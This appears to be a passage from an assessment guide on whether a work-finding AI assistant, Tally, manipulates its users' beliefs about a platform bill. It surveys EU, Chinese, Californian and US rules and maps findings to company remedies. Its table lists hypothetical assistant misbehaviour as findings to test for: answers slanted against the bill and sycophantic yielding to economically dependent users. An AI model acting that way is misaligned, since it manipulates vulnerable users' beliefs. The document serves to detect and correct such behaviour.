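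**Independent belief checks** could catch what the other safeguards miss. The company could give a random group of new users a version of Tally that answers questions about the bill only with links to outside sources. A polling firm would survey this group and a random group of ordinary users every three months. With about 840 people in each group, the survey would probably detect a 3-point difference, under the assumptions used earlier. Frequent checks will sometimes raise a false alarm, so the firm should repeat the survey after any surprising result before the company acts on it. The company should never see individual answers, because it also decides who gets work.

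### What the law covers in late 2026

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

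A change of belief alone is therefore not enough. If Tally misled Mara about the bill and she signed a petition, it would be hard to show significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That ban comes closest to covering economic dependence, but it is unclear whether relying on an app for a third of one's income would count. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 count psychological and financial harm, and leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Openly paying Mara for a post would probably fall outside it too.

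China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, target repeated interaction. The draft published in December 2025 would have required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It would also have barred providers from obstructing users who wanted to leave a companion service, or from making dependence a design goal. An assessor should check the adopted text for the exact duties. Such rules do little about paid posts or job allocation, and an assistant that mainly finds people work may not count as human-like.

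California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Mara is an adult, so she wouldn't get this reminder. The law excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and it doesn't address payment, economic dependence or slanted answers about legislation.

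Rules on paid endorsements address some of the ways payment can change beliefs. Guides from the US Federal Trade Commission call for endorsers to clearly disclose any connection with a seller that readers wouldn't expect. A separate rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from paying for consumer reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Both concern products and services, so they probably don't apply to posts about a bill. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, can require labels on paid messages meant to influence legislation. A label would protect Mara's readers, but she may still convince herself by writing the post.

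Labour law helps more with economic dependence. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to implement a directive on platform work, which requires a human to decide on account suspensions and lets workers take their ratings with them. The directive could cover a company like Tally's, but it doesn't guarantee anyone another source of income.

### From finding to action for Tally

The company should correct unequal pay or penalties for critics as soon as it finds them in its records, even without proof that anyone's beliefs have changed. It should have stronger evidence before adopting safeguards that take away something useful to users, such as memory or access.

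| What the assessor finds | What the company should do | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Posts against the bill earn more | Pay both sides equally, or stop paying for posts about legislation | Submit new paired posts after every change to the pay formula |
| Writing paid posts changes beliefs, even at equal pay | Stop buying one-sided arguments and send past writers a balanced account | Repeat the disguised survey some weeks later |
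| Critics get fewer jobs | Allocate work by a published rule and compensate those who lost work | Repeat the test with paired accounts |
| Users fear a penalty that doesn't exist | Guarantee that opinions won't affect work, with outside audits | Ask users what they think happens to critics |
| Users can't afford to leave | Make ratings portable and give four weeks' notice | Compare the cost of switching with users' savings |
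| Tally is unusually negative about the platform bill | Find the instruction, source or training data responsible and correct it | Have graders compare it with the underlying model again |
| Tally gives in more often to dependent users | Retrain it, without making it reject valid corrections | Report results separately for each type of user |
| Beliefs shift further after twelve conversations than after four | Stop Tally from raising the bill and show outside sources by default | Randomly assign new users to the old and new versions |
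| Users agree with the company only inside Tally | Treat this as compliance and keep political answers away from job allocation | Compare answers in the app with the polling firm's survey |
| A few users develop severe delusions | Offer human help, and suspend the features involved while investigating | Review complaints and very long conversations separately |
| The study finds no shift but could have missed a small one | Report the smallest shift it could have detected, and don't claim that Tally is safe | Continue the independent belief checks |
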